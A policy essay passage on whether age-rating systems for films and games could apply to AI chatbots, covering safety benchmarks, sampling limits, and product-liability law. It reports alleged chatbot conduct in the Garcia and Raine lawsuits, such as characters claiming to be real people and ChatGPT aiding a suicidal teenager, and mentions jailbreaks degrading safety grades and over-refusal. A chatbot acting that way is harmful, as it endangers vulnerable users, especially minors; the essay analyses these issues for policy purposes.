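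Retailers also had a political reason to improve. California had passed a law against selling violent games to minors, and the industry was challenging it in the Supreme Court. In April 2011 the retailers' association, EMA (2011), presented the latest FTC figures as proof that self-regulation worked and that the law was unnecessary. The court struck the law down two months later, and Justice Scalia's opinion praised the ESRB system. Sales to minors were still at 13% a year after the ruling, so the improvement seems to have outlasted the threat of the law, at least for a while.

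The ESRB still advertises that shops stop 87% of underage buyers. That figure is more than a decade old and covers only in-store purchases. It doesn't count a 14-year-old who downloads a game at home with a parent's saved password.

### Do parents use them?

In surveys around 2000, about 80% of American parents said they used film ratings, but only 39% used television ratings. Many parents misread the television codes. Some thought "FV", which stands for fantasy violence, meant "family viewing". Film ratings are easier to use, because the parent sees one symbol when choosing a film. Television ratings combine age categories with letters for content, and parents who want the V-chip to block programs have to set it up first.

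Recent figures for games are better than the earlier ones for television. In a 2025 survey that the ESRB cites, 83% of parents whose children play games knew its ratings and 77% regularly checked them before buying. In PEGI's survey of 5,114 European parents, 79% recognised its age symbols. Of the parents asked about using them, half said they always followed the guidance and another quarter said they sometimes did. This means roughly 60% of all the parents surveyed follow the labels at least sometimes, and about 40% always do.

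These are parents' own accounts, collected for the organisations that issue the ratings, and few people like to admit ignoring an age limit. PEGI also found that 52% of parents want the final say over what their children play, and another 23% would accept someone else's decision if they could override it. Ratings suit these parents well but do little for children whose parents take no interest in what they play.

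### The labels that websites never adopted

The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA) was the attempt most like a labelling scheme for AI output. It grew out of RSACi, a system that Microsoft included in its Internet Explorer browser in the 1990s. Website owners would answer simple questions about whether their sites showed, for instance, bare breasts or gambling. The answers would become a label that a browser could read, and parents would choose what to block. ICRA had money from the European Union and support from some of the largest internet companies, but by 2008 it had effectively closed.

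In *ICRAfail* (2009), Phil Archer, who worked at the Internet Content Rating Association for eight years, explains what went wrong there and accepts part of the blame. Staff used to say their database held about 100,000 sites, but he doubts that even 10,000 ever carried a label. He never had the means to count them.

The filters could not work because so few sites had labels. A filter that reads labels had to either block every unlabelled site, which would have shut off most of the web, or allow them all, which would have let through most of what parents wanted to avoid. Because the filters didn't work, website owners had no reason to add the labels that would have fixed them. ICRA hoped to solve this by getting the 100 most popular sites to label themselves, since most people spend their time on a few sites, but it never came close, and even most of the companies on its own board didn't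 label their sites.

Accurate labelling also took work that nobody wanted to pay for. *Web content labelling*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes how the British newspaper *The Sun* correctly labelled its pictures of topless women but gave every news page the same scores, even on a day when the main story was about a child's rape. Honest site owners had trouble too. A British government page on attitudes to drugs quoted members of the public swearing. Labelling it for bad language would have made a serious report look crude, but omitting the label would have been inaccurate.

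ICRA's poor software made things worse. Its filter asked parents to decide on 46 separate kinds of content, and some had to wipe their hard drives to get rid of it. Trusted organisations were supposed to offer ready-made settings, but national film boards refused because a single unsuitable site that slipped through would have embarrassed them. Archer doesn't think better funding would have saved ICRA. He believes that even with every site labelled and a filter that worked, only a handful of parents would have used it, since most expect somebody else to keep the internet safe. The ESRB also tried rating websites, starting in 1997, and gave up in 2003.

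One web label did catch on, a tag meaning "restricted to adults" that the American pornography industry designed. It was identical on every page and easy for filters to recognise. Pornography sites had reason to use it because they wanted to keep children out and avoid compulsory labels. Archer considers the tag technically crude but a political success. However, it could only identify sites that were willing to call themselves pornographic.

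In a shorter paper, *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail*, Archer adds that the worst dangers online are scams, manipulation and people who prey on the vulnerable. Swindlers will not label their own sites as fraudulent. Archer thinks filters should analyse the content itself and treat labels as one clue among several.

### When self-rating works

Archer says that every labelling scheme needs an answer to the question "why bother?" Publishers of console games have a good reason to get a rating, because all the console makers require one before a game can be sold to their customers. Since these few companies control what reaches the console, parental controls have hardly any unrated games to deal with. Nobody had that control over the web, so ICRA had to ask millions of site owners to label their sites voluntarily.

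Having few gatekeepers helps only if they insist on accurate labels. Apple and Google control most of the market for mobile games, but both sold popular games with undisclosed loot boxes. PEGI notes that neither Apple's iOS store nor Steam, the largest shop for PC games, uses its system. Shops that sold boxed games became stricter once they trained and tested their staff, and a digital store could be as strict by refusing to list a game until its label is accurate.

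A threat of law also helps if companies believe it. Xiao and Lund cite earlier research which found that 95.6% of games with loot boxes disclosed the odds in China, where the law requires it, compared with 64% in Britain, where only Apple's rules did. The gap is large, though the countries differ in other ways and many Chinese disclosures were hard to find. The British government had also said it would consider legislation if self-regulation failed, but most of the companies did nothing. A law can be just as ineffective. Belgium treats loot boxes as illegal gambling, but in 2022 they were still on sale in 82 of its 100 highest-grossing iPhone games.

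Germany shows how a law can work through a rating body. It updated its youth protection law, the German rating body tightened its criteria in 2023, and PEGI cites consistency with the German standard as a reason for its own reform. Legal pressure is still growing. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed banning games from selling loot boxes to anyone under 18, although the European Parliament and member states have yet to agree.

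Finally, rating works best on a finished product. A film is the same in every cinema, so one panel can watch it once and the rating stays accurate. Games are harder to rate because players make choices and publishers release updates, but a publisher can still record the worst scenes. Nobody can record in advance what players will write to each other or build inside a game. PEGI's code leaves such material out of the rating and requires publishers to ban harmful content, remove it quickly and provide a way to report it. A chatbot's replies are more like that unrated material than like a film.

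## Can a chatbot be given a rating?

Unlike a film, a chatbot has no finished content for a ratings board to review, and two people using the same app may see entirely different content. One might get help with a tax form while the other role-plays a horror story.

A chatbot can also behave differently late in a conversation than at the start. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Developers also update the model behind an app, often without changing the app's name, so a rating might be out of date within months even if the board could read every reply.

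### How game ratings treat unwritten content

American game ratings, like PEGI's, have not covered what players say to each other. According to Verizon, the phone company, games that let players share their own content carry the notice "Online Interactions Not Rated by the ESRB". ESRB's *Ratings Guide* also describes a "Users Interact" notice, which warns that players may be exposed to unfiltered content from other players. This notice does not affect the age rating, so a game rated suitable for everyone can let strangers talk to a child.

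Leaving conversation out of a rating is tolerable for a game, since most of what the player sees comes from the publisher. In a chatbot, conversation is nearly the whole product, so a rating that left it out would cover little of what the user sees.

PEGI still can't rate what players say to each other, but it now rates the safeguards around it. RPC's *PEGI updates age ratings and interactive risk criteria for video games* explains that PEGI's new criteria consider whether players can block and report each other. Reed Smith reports that at least one of Germany's similar criteria applied to about 30% of the games submitted there in 2024. About a third of those games, or one in ten overall, got a higher age rating as a result. The ESRB has no plans to adopt such criteria, according to TechSpot.

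### What a sample of conversations can show

A rating body could also have testers hold many conversations with a chatbot and count how often each kind of content appeared. The rating would have to be based on frequency because a chatbot has some chance of producing almost anything. Film raters can base a rating on the worst scene, but rating chatbots by their worst output would put them all in the strictest category.

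Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations on teenagers' accounts and never get explicit sexual content. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

In a billion conversations, a rate of 0.1% would mean:

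0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 clean tests can't rule out a million cases. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible cases in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
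| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Whether a limit is good enough depends on the content. A million stray swear words in a teenagers' mode would matter little, but a million replies encouraging suicide would be a catastrophe. Sampling therefore works best for common, mild content and worst for the rare failures parents most want to know about. Software can send millions of single questions, but each test that imitates a month of nightly role-play takes much longer.

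These limits also hold only if the tests resemble real use, and they rarely do. Real conversations are private, so testers usually write their own. They concentrate on risky subjects, so failures are more common in the tests than in real use, which is mostly everyday requests such as recipes and help with spreadsheets. But testers also miss things that real users try, and few testers talk to a chatbot for weeks.

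A determined user is even harder to represent, because he will reword a request until something works. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 63%. Most people won't try that often, but a teenager can copy wording that worked for somebody else.

Finally, a person or program has to recognise the failures. If that checker catches only 80% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 tests with no detected failures rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%.

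### Automated tests

MLCommons, an industry-backed non-profit that develops tests for AI systems, runs the closest thing to such a sample. The official version of its AILuminate safety test gives a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, covering 12 hazards from violent crime to defamation. Another 12,000 prompts are public so developers can practise. A group of AI models then judges which replies violate a written standard.

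Each test is a single prompt and a single reply, so AILuminate can't detect a chatbot that drifts over a long conversation. If the hidden prompts are evenly divided, each hazard gets only 1,000, and a chatbot that passed them all could still fail on 0.3% of similar prompts.

MLCommons bases most of the grades on how each system compares with a reference based on the two best-performing small models that anyone can download. The last column below shows what the grades would mean if the reference gave violating replies to 2% of prompts, an invented figure.

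| Grade | Violating replies | If the reference's rate were 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below about 0.1%, whatever the reference's rate | Below about 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | Below 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference's rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference's rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's rate | Above 6% |

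A relative grade helps a business choose between chatbots, but a parent can't tell from it whether any of them is safe enough. The grade's meaning can also change when MLCommons adopts a better reference.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent. All 15 date from 2024, and their developers have since released stronger models, so these grades are of little use for judging the chatbots people use today.

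The grades also reflect how systems respond to users who don't try very hard to get around the safeguards. MLCommons has a separate test for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nearly every system scored worse under these attacks, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons did not name the systems in that draft test, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

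MLCommons warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. It also lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing but are missing from the results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked to be left out. A parent can't tell whether such a company had something to hide or disliked the test. The companies that take part have some influence over the test, since MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the organisations whose staff have worked in the group behind AILuminate.

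AILuminate's ratings may not encourage better warnings, because one of its rules treats medical, legal or financial advice as a violation if the reply has no disclaimer. A developer could therefore improve its grade by putting back the general disclaimers that helped users least in experiments.

### Human testers

Common Sense Media relies more on people. Its first AI ratings covered ten products and appeared in November 2023, according to Axios' *Common Sense's new AI ratings find more data makes AI less safe* (2023). Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* compares the organisation's approach to the independent crash tests that helped make cars safer.

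Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the procedure. Researchers pose as different kinds of teenagers, including curious, vulnerable and provocative ones, and where possible use accounts with the protections for minors turned on. They hold short and long conversations and often repeat a prompt, because a chatbot may answer differently each time. They then judge the product against eight principles, such as fairness and careful use of data, and test it for severe harms, such as helping users with self-harm or disordered eating.

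The overall rating has five levels, from Minimal to Unacceptable, and depends on how bad each documented harm would be and how likely it is. It isn't an average, so excellent algebra doesn't offset dangerous advice about suicide. In the organisation's table, a severe harm counts as High risk even when it is unlikely, and as Unacceptable when it is merely infrequent. Applied strictly, the table would give almost any general-purpose chatbot a poor rating, because testers who look long enough will probably find one severe failure. The researchers also use their own judgement.

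They also set minimum standards for some tests. A chatbot currently has to recognise at least 95% of clear statements that a user is in crisis. Sampling can check this threshold quite easily, since 59 representative tests without a miss would support it with 95% confidence. But a chatbot that only just met the standard would still miss one in twenty teenagers who clearly said they were in crisis.

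In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT High risk and OpenAI's video generator Sora Unacceptable. A year later it rated ChatGPT for Teens Unacceptable. It has also judged Grok unsafe for teenagers. CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren't good for addressing teens' mental health* describes an assessment that rated four major chatbots an Unacceptable risk for mental health support.

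These ratings look much harsher than AILuminate's, but the two schemes measure different things. A model can be rated Good compared with its rivals even if all of them are unsuitable for a distressed 14-year-old. Rating a specific use, such as mental health support, is also more informative than a single rating for everything a chatbot can do.

Common Sense Media completes its assessments whether or not the company cooperates, so a company can't opt out as it can with AILuminate. But Common Sense Media can't make anyone display the result or withdraw a product. It says the AI companies that help fund it have no control over its findings. The comparison with crash tests is also imperfect, because a car of the same model will crumple in much the same way next year, while a chatbot may behave differently after an update.

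### Developers' own answers

Most parents are more likely to see an age rating in an app store than either of those assessments. Apple determines an app's rating from a questionnaire the developer fills in. Apple told developers to count what AI assistants and chatbots produce when reporting how often an app contains sensitive content, according to 9to5Mac. It required answers to the updated questions by 31 January 2026.

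Under Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*, an app's rating can depend heavily on how often content appears. Sexual content or nudity that isn't explicit leads to a 13+ rating if it is infrequent and 18+ if it is frequent, but the definitions give no number that separates the two. The developer of an ordinary app can review its scenes and make a reasonable judgement. With a chatbot, the frequency depends on what users request, so sexual content might be rare across all users but constant for one of them.

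Apple has a more practical rule for companions. It rates an app 18+ if the app has a persistent virtual companion that engages users in romantic or sexual exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". The rating depends on the feature, so Apple doesn't need to know what the companion will say. That makes the rule easy to check, but a mildly flirtatious companion gets the same rating as a highly sexual one.

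For the explicit short story, Apple's system works more like a refusal than a label, because it bars apps with even infrequent graphic sexual content from the App Store. Google's Play Store uses IARC, a questionnaire-based system through which ESRB also handles apps that are available only online. Neither Apple's nor Google's method requires repeated, independent testing to check a chatbot developer's answers. Developers often gave incomplete answers about loot boxes, even though those are much easier to count.

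### Meta's borrowed film rating

On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that content for teenagers on Instagram would be "guided by" the American film rating PG-13. Meta chose a rating that parents already knew, to try to avoid having to explain a new system. It planned to apply the same standard to its AI chatbots, including the characters that users can talk to, so that teenagers would not get replies that seemed out of place in a PG-13 film.

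The Motion Picture Association, which owns the PG-13 trademark, objected the same day and sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. In the letter, it called Meta's claim "literally false and highly misleading" (Engadget, *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13*). The association also said the comparison could erode trust in film ratings (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*).

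Meta and the Motion Picture Association settled in March 2026. According to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta would greatly reduce its references to PG-13 from 15 April. Where it still used the term, it would add a disclaimer that the association was not rating or endorsing anything on Instagram. Meta kept its underlying content rules. The announcement covers Teen Accounts and does not mention the AI characters.

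Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram's Use Of 'PG-13'* calls the dispute silly, and Meta had a reasonable purpose in using the label. In a survey cited in EMARKETER's *Meta retreats from PG-13 label for Teen Accounts after MPA challenge*, 90% of American parents said the label made it easier to understand what teenagers would probably see. But parents can still be wrong about what the label means. They may reasonably assume that somebody has checked the content, as film board members do by watching each film in full. The Motion Picture Association also had a brand to protect, but that doesn't make its objection wrong.

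Film rating criteria are hard to apply to chatbots. American raters usually give an R to a film that uses one of the harsher sexual swear words more than once. A chatbot has no running time, so it isn't clear whether such a limit should apply to a single reply, an evening of conversation or a year of it. Meta could use PG-13 as a general guide, but it would have to write most of the rules itself.

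### Who would run a rating body?

An article on ProMarket, a website published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes a voluntary rating system modelled on Hollywood's film ratings. Developers could submit their systems to independent evaluators and receive labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Large and small developers, regulators, academics and consumer groups would share control of the rating system, and their representatives would serve temporary terms so that no group could take over. State attorneys general could use existing laws against deceptive practices to pursue companies that lied about their ratings.

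The proposed body would be more independent than a company that labels its own chatbot. The article suggests public money to help attorneys general hire technical staff, but doesn't settle who would pay for the evaluations. If developers paid, the body would have the same conflict of interest as the film and games boards. Developers could also stay out of a voluntary system, unless app stores, schools or parents insisted on a rating.

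Other proposals from 2026 rely on government instead. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require independent audits of certain AI systems, parental settings, and designs that protect children. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop national tests of chatbots' safety for minors. The centre would then evaluate the chatbots that minors use most. Audits and government tests could supply the evidence for a rating, though neither proposal is mainly about giving parents a label. None of these plans appears to have produced a working rating body for chatbots yet.

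Any organization that rated chatbots would need the power to test the product users get, including after major updates, and to withdraw a rating that was no longer accurate. It would also need enough money to keep testing for as long as the chatbot stayed on sale.

### Rating the filter

Supporters of ratings have a good answer to the problem of unfinished content, which is that a rating body can certify the filter (the training and software that keep certain content out) instead of everything a chatbot might write. PEGI already takes this approach when it considers blocking and reporting tools. AILuminate graded the same two Mistral models Fair on their own and Good with a program that moderated their answers, which shows that the approach can work.

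A useful label could therefore give a test result for a named version of a chatbot, such as that its teenage mode withheld explicit sexual content in 99.8% of tests. Parents would learn much more from this than from "PG-13". But the label would measure how reliably the chatbot refuses, so it would no longer be true if the company removed the restriction and relied on the label alone.

AILuminate's rules show the same dependence, since they count writing pornography as a violation. A chatbot that gave an adult the explicit story he asked for would lose marks, while one that refused every request would have no violating replies and could be graded Excellent. Rating bodies could correct this by also testing harmless requests and publishing how often the chatbot refuses them beside its failure rate. A parent could then choose a strict mode that is still useful, and an adult could see how much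 each mode withholds.

Ratings might help a company relax its rules for some users, since it could offer an adult mode with fewer refusals and an honest 18+ label. But the label would be informative only if the mode kept some limits. A label like "Adults only: may contain anything" is easy to certify, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about what the chatbot will do.

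## Does the law accept a warning in place of a safer design?

In the United States, a company that labelled its chatbot "Adults only: may contain anything" might not be protected in court, even though it had warned users. The main obstacle is product liability, the law under which people injured by a defective product can sue whoever made or sold it. Courts generally treat a missing warning and an unsafe design as separate defects, and in many states a good warning doesn't excuse a bad design.

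### Bad warnings and bad designs

In a failure-to-warn case, the injured person argues that the product needed a better notice of its dangers. In a design case, they argue that the manufacturer should have built the product differently, and they usually have to show that a safer and reasonable design was available. This makes design cases harder to bring, since it takes an engineer to propose a safer tyre, for example, while almost anyone can think of another sentence for the label after an accident. Twerski and Henderson, two law professors, complain that a failure-to-warn claim can reach a jury on rhetoric alone.

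The professors helped write the current Restatement of Torts on product liability. Restatements are summaries of American law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They don't bind courts unless courts adopt them, but many courts have adopted parts of this one and its 1965 predecessor. Under comment j in the 1965 edition, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and follow it, and a product that was safe for anyone who followed the warning was not defective.

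The 1998 edition, the Restatement (Third), reversed this in comment l, which ends, "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." A manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger from the design must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk. If no reasonable redesign exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability notes that a warning may not reach the user, the user may not be paying attention, or the user may lack the motivation to follow it. A chatbot warning has to overcome much the same problems. The Restatement gives the example of a worker who loses his balance on the back of a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the machinery, next to a warning in large red letters to keep feet away. He could have slipped even if he had read the warning every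 day for years.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court applied the new rule to a warning that was hard to fault. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when it exploded. A label on the tyre warned against that mismatch and against ever leaning over the tyre, as Martinez was doing, and showed a worker thrown into the air. But he thought the sizes matched, because a 16-inch tyre had just come off the same wheel. His expert testified that a stronger wire in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion, and a competitor had used such a wire in similar tyres since 1982. The jury found the tyre defective, and the court upheld that finding by five votes to four.

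### The case for letting a warning be enough

In his dissent, Justice Nathan Hecht accepted comment l but thought the majority had misapplied it. He argued that a court should compare the redesigned product with the existing product and its warning, not just the two designs. Following the label would have prevented Martinez's accident, while the stronger wire would only have made it less likely. Manufacturers had sold thousands of tyres with such a label, and only one other person had claimed an injury from one. Hecht also pointed to aerosol cans, which nobody considers defective merely because they explode in a fire.

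Another objection is about freedom. Ausness (2014) says in *Danger Is My Business* that personal autonomy and consumer choice may sometimes outweigh safety, because people are entitled to take risks and to buy cheaper but less safe products. Critics of chatbot refusals make much the same argument.

Hecht's objection is strong where a warning can be shown to leave little risk. That would be hard to show for most chatbot warnings, which barely changed behaviour in experiments. The argument from autonomy is stronger for an adult who understands and accepts the danger than for someone who misreads the situation, as Martinez did when he misjudged the wheel.

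Not every state has abandoned the old rule. South Carolina wrote the 1965 comments into its statute, and federal judges have since held that adequate warnings defeat design claims there. In July 2026 a federal appeals court asked the state's supreme court whether those rulings are correct. Judge Benjamin's opinion in *Near v. Enerco Group, Inc* (2026) concerns Doug Belger, who died after a propane heater in his nephew's workshop allegedly set his clothes on fire. The manual and a removable tag listed how far to keep clothing from the heater, but Belger had received neither. According to the family's expert, the only warning he could have seen was the word "HOT" stamped on the metal.

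The trial court had excluded that expert's evidence and therefore treated the warnings as adequate. It then rejected the design claim without deciding whether the design was safe. If South Carolina keeps the 1965 rule, a warning can defeat a design claim even when the person who died never received most of it. The same could happen with a chatbot's warnings when a parent accepts the terms but a child uses the chatbot.

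Safety engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. *Remove Child Before Washing* (Moore and Lewis, 2021) explains that a manufacturer should remove a hazard if it can do so without ruining the product, put a guard around it if it can't, and rely on a warning only when neither is possible. Training a chatbot not to produce dangerous content roughly corresponds to removing the hazard, and an age gate or an output filter corresponds to a guard. A company that replaced refusals with warnings would be replacing the most preferred method with the least preferred.

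That doesn't make every refusal legally necessary, because the safer design must also be reasonable. The Texas court noted that the law does not require a manufacturer to destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe. Taking the sex out of an explicit short story destroys what the reader wanted, so a court that followed comment l could well accept a warning there. The question would rarely come up, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and an adult's regret over a story is neither. The maker of a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager has a much weaker defense, since the chatbot could withhold the encouragement and remain just as useful.

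### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI came close to testing these rules on a chatbot. Her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. She alleged that he had spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, become dependent on them, and withdrawn from his family and basketball team. Until August 2024, the app's age rating listed it as suitable for ages 12 and up.

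The chat screen carried a small disclaimer, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Garcia argued that the product undermined it. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked, and that one her son talked to presented itself as a licensed therapist. The company later adopted a fuller notice, which told users that the chatbot was not a real person and that they should treat everything it said as fiction.

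The contradiction Garcia alleged would undermine the warning, because a 14-year-old who doubted the small print could ask the character and get the opposite answer. The 12+ rating could also count against the company, because under the Restatement (Third), one factor in judging a product's design is what buyers expect from the way the company presents it.

Character Technologies mainly argued that its app was not legally a product and that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the claims. The adequacy of its disclaimers was not its main defence. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes the company's argument that the suit would violate the rights of "millions of C.AI users" to take part in and receive protected speech.

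In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. A judge at that stage must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), contains no findings about what happened to Setzer. She also kept Google in the case, because Garcia had alleged that it contributed technology to the app and knew of the dangers. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

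Conway ruled that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes this passage from the order. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A character's declarations of love are harder to classify, because they consist of words but the company designed the characters to talk like people. A company that replaced refusals with warnings would often face this question, since refusals usually withhold text.

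A filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the disclaimers were adequate, whether the design was defective, or whether either had contributed to Setzer's death. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

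### Raine v. OpenAI

A case against OpenAI raises a harder question, because its chatbot did more than display small print. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in a California court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company never ended a conversation. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn.

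In October 2025 the family added an allegation that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that the company replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to keep talking, listen, and encourage the user to seek support. If that is accurate, OpenAI did roughly what critics of refusals recommend, on one of the most dangerous subjects. The change also had a respectable reason, since a curt refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected.

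OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT and that he had got around its safeguards. OpenAI cited its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm.

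The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot could refer a boy to a hotline 100 times and still give him dangerous help in between. Under comment l, the referrals would not defeat the design claim if the family could prove that a reasonable alternative, such as ending those conversations or alerting a parent, would have prevented his death. But a jury could weigh the referrals in deciding whether the design was reasonably safe. Adam's earlier history could also matter to whether ChatGPT caused his death. The terms of use look like a weaker defence, because a company can foresee that teenagers will not read them. No court appears to have decided between the two accounts yet.

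OpenAI now faces many other suits. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, announced separate actions against it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states have the same lawyers and that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August. These are also allegations, and a settlement like Meta's would again leave the legal questions undecided.

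### Statutes on warnings, age and behaviour

Lawmakers can decide what a chatbot's maker owes its users without waiting for courts. Their laws and bills combine three kinds of duty, which the table lists separately. The table describes the GUARD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, as introduced in October 2025.

| Law or proposal | Notice to users | Age check | Change in the chatbot's behaviour |
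|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Not human, at the start and every three hours | No | Must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Not human, if users could be misled; a reminder to known minors every three hours | No | Must have a protocol against suicide content; limits on sexual content for known minors |
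| GUARD Act, a federal bill | Not human, at the start and every 30 minutes | Yes, for every user | No companions for minors; criminal penalties for some sexual or suicide-related conduct |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty in force since August 2026 | AI, unless this is obvious | No | None under this duty |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | AI, with a reminder after two hours of continuous use | Must identify minors | Must respond to signs of dependence; a person takes over in a suicide crisis |

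Each of these laws requires a notice that the user is talking to an AI. This requirement is cheap and easy to enforce, but such reminders had little effect in experiments. The parts of the New York and California laws that change how the chatbot behaves are more promising. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* singles out California's rules on suicidal content and on sexually explicit content for minors.

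Those sexual limits only require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing a minor explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. They don't cover a written story about two fictional adults. They also apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, and SB 243 does not require it to find out.

On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared this would amount to a ban on minors using such tools. His concern had some basis, because no company can show that a language model is incapable of a particular reply. A duty to take reasonable measures is easier to meet, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a company did enough.

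Following one of these laws doesn't settle a company's liability either. SB 243 lets injured users sue for violations and leaves their other legal claims intact. Under the Restatement (Third), compliance with a safety statute counts in a manufacturer's favour but doesn't rule out a defect, so a company could show every reminder California requires and still lose a design case.

By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose, who warns of a patchwork of laws that would complicate compliance without protecting children. Which products these bills cover matters as much as what they require. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to word the rules to exclude some of their key products. For instance, a law that covers only "companions" may miss a general assistant that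 a lonely teenager uses as a companion.

Congress is divided over online child safety. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House approved a package of measures in June 2026. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some about chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

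Other federal bills focus on what chatbots do. One from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, and would require safeguards for parents, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. That would settle by statute whether product liability law covers chatbots, a question Conway answered only for Garcia's claims.

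The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under its preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which is almost the same position as comment l. The AI Act's disclosure duty is thus only a minimum, and the Act separately bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. China's draft goes furthest in regulating the relationship between user and chatbot, since it would make companies assess users' emotions and dependence. These assessments might catch a crisis that a notice would miss, but companies would have to monitor very private conversations to make them.

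### What the First Amendment allows

American lawmakers have less freedom than European or Chinese ones, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid speech or compel it. A mandatory warning is compelled speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Courts apply a much stricter test to other compelled messages.

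Courts can block a required warning if its claims are disputed or it takes up too much space. In March 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the government's new picture warnings for cigarettes, whose dangers are well established. The same month, the same court blocked a Texas requirement that pornography sites display health warnings, including one that pornography weakens brain function, because the claims were scientifically disputed. In 2019, another appeals court blocked San Francisco's warning on advertisements for sugary drinks because of its size, which would have been a fifth of each advertisement.

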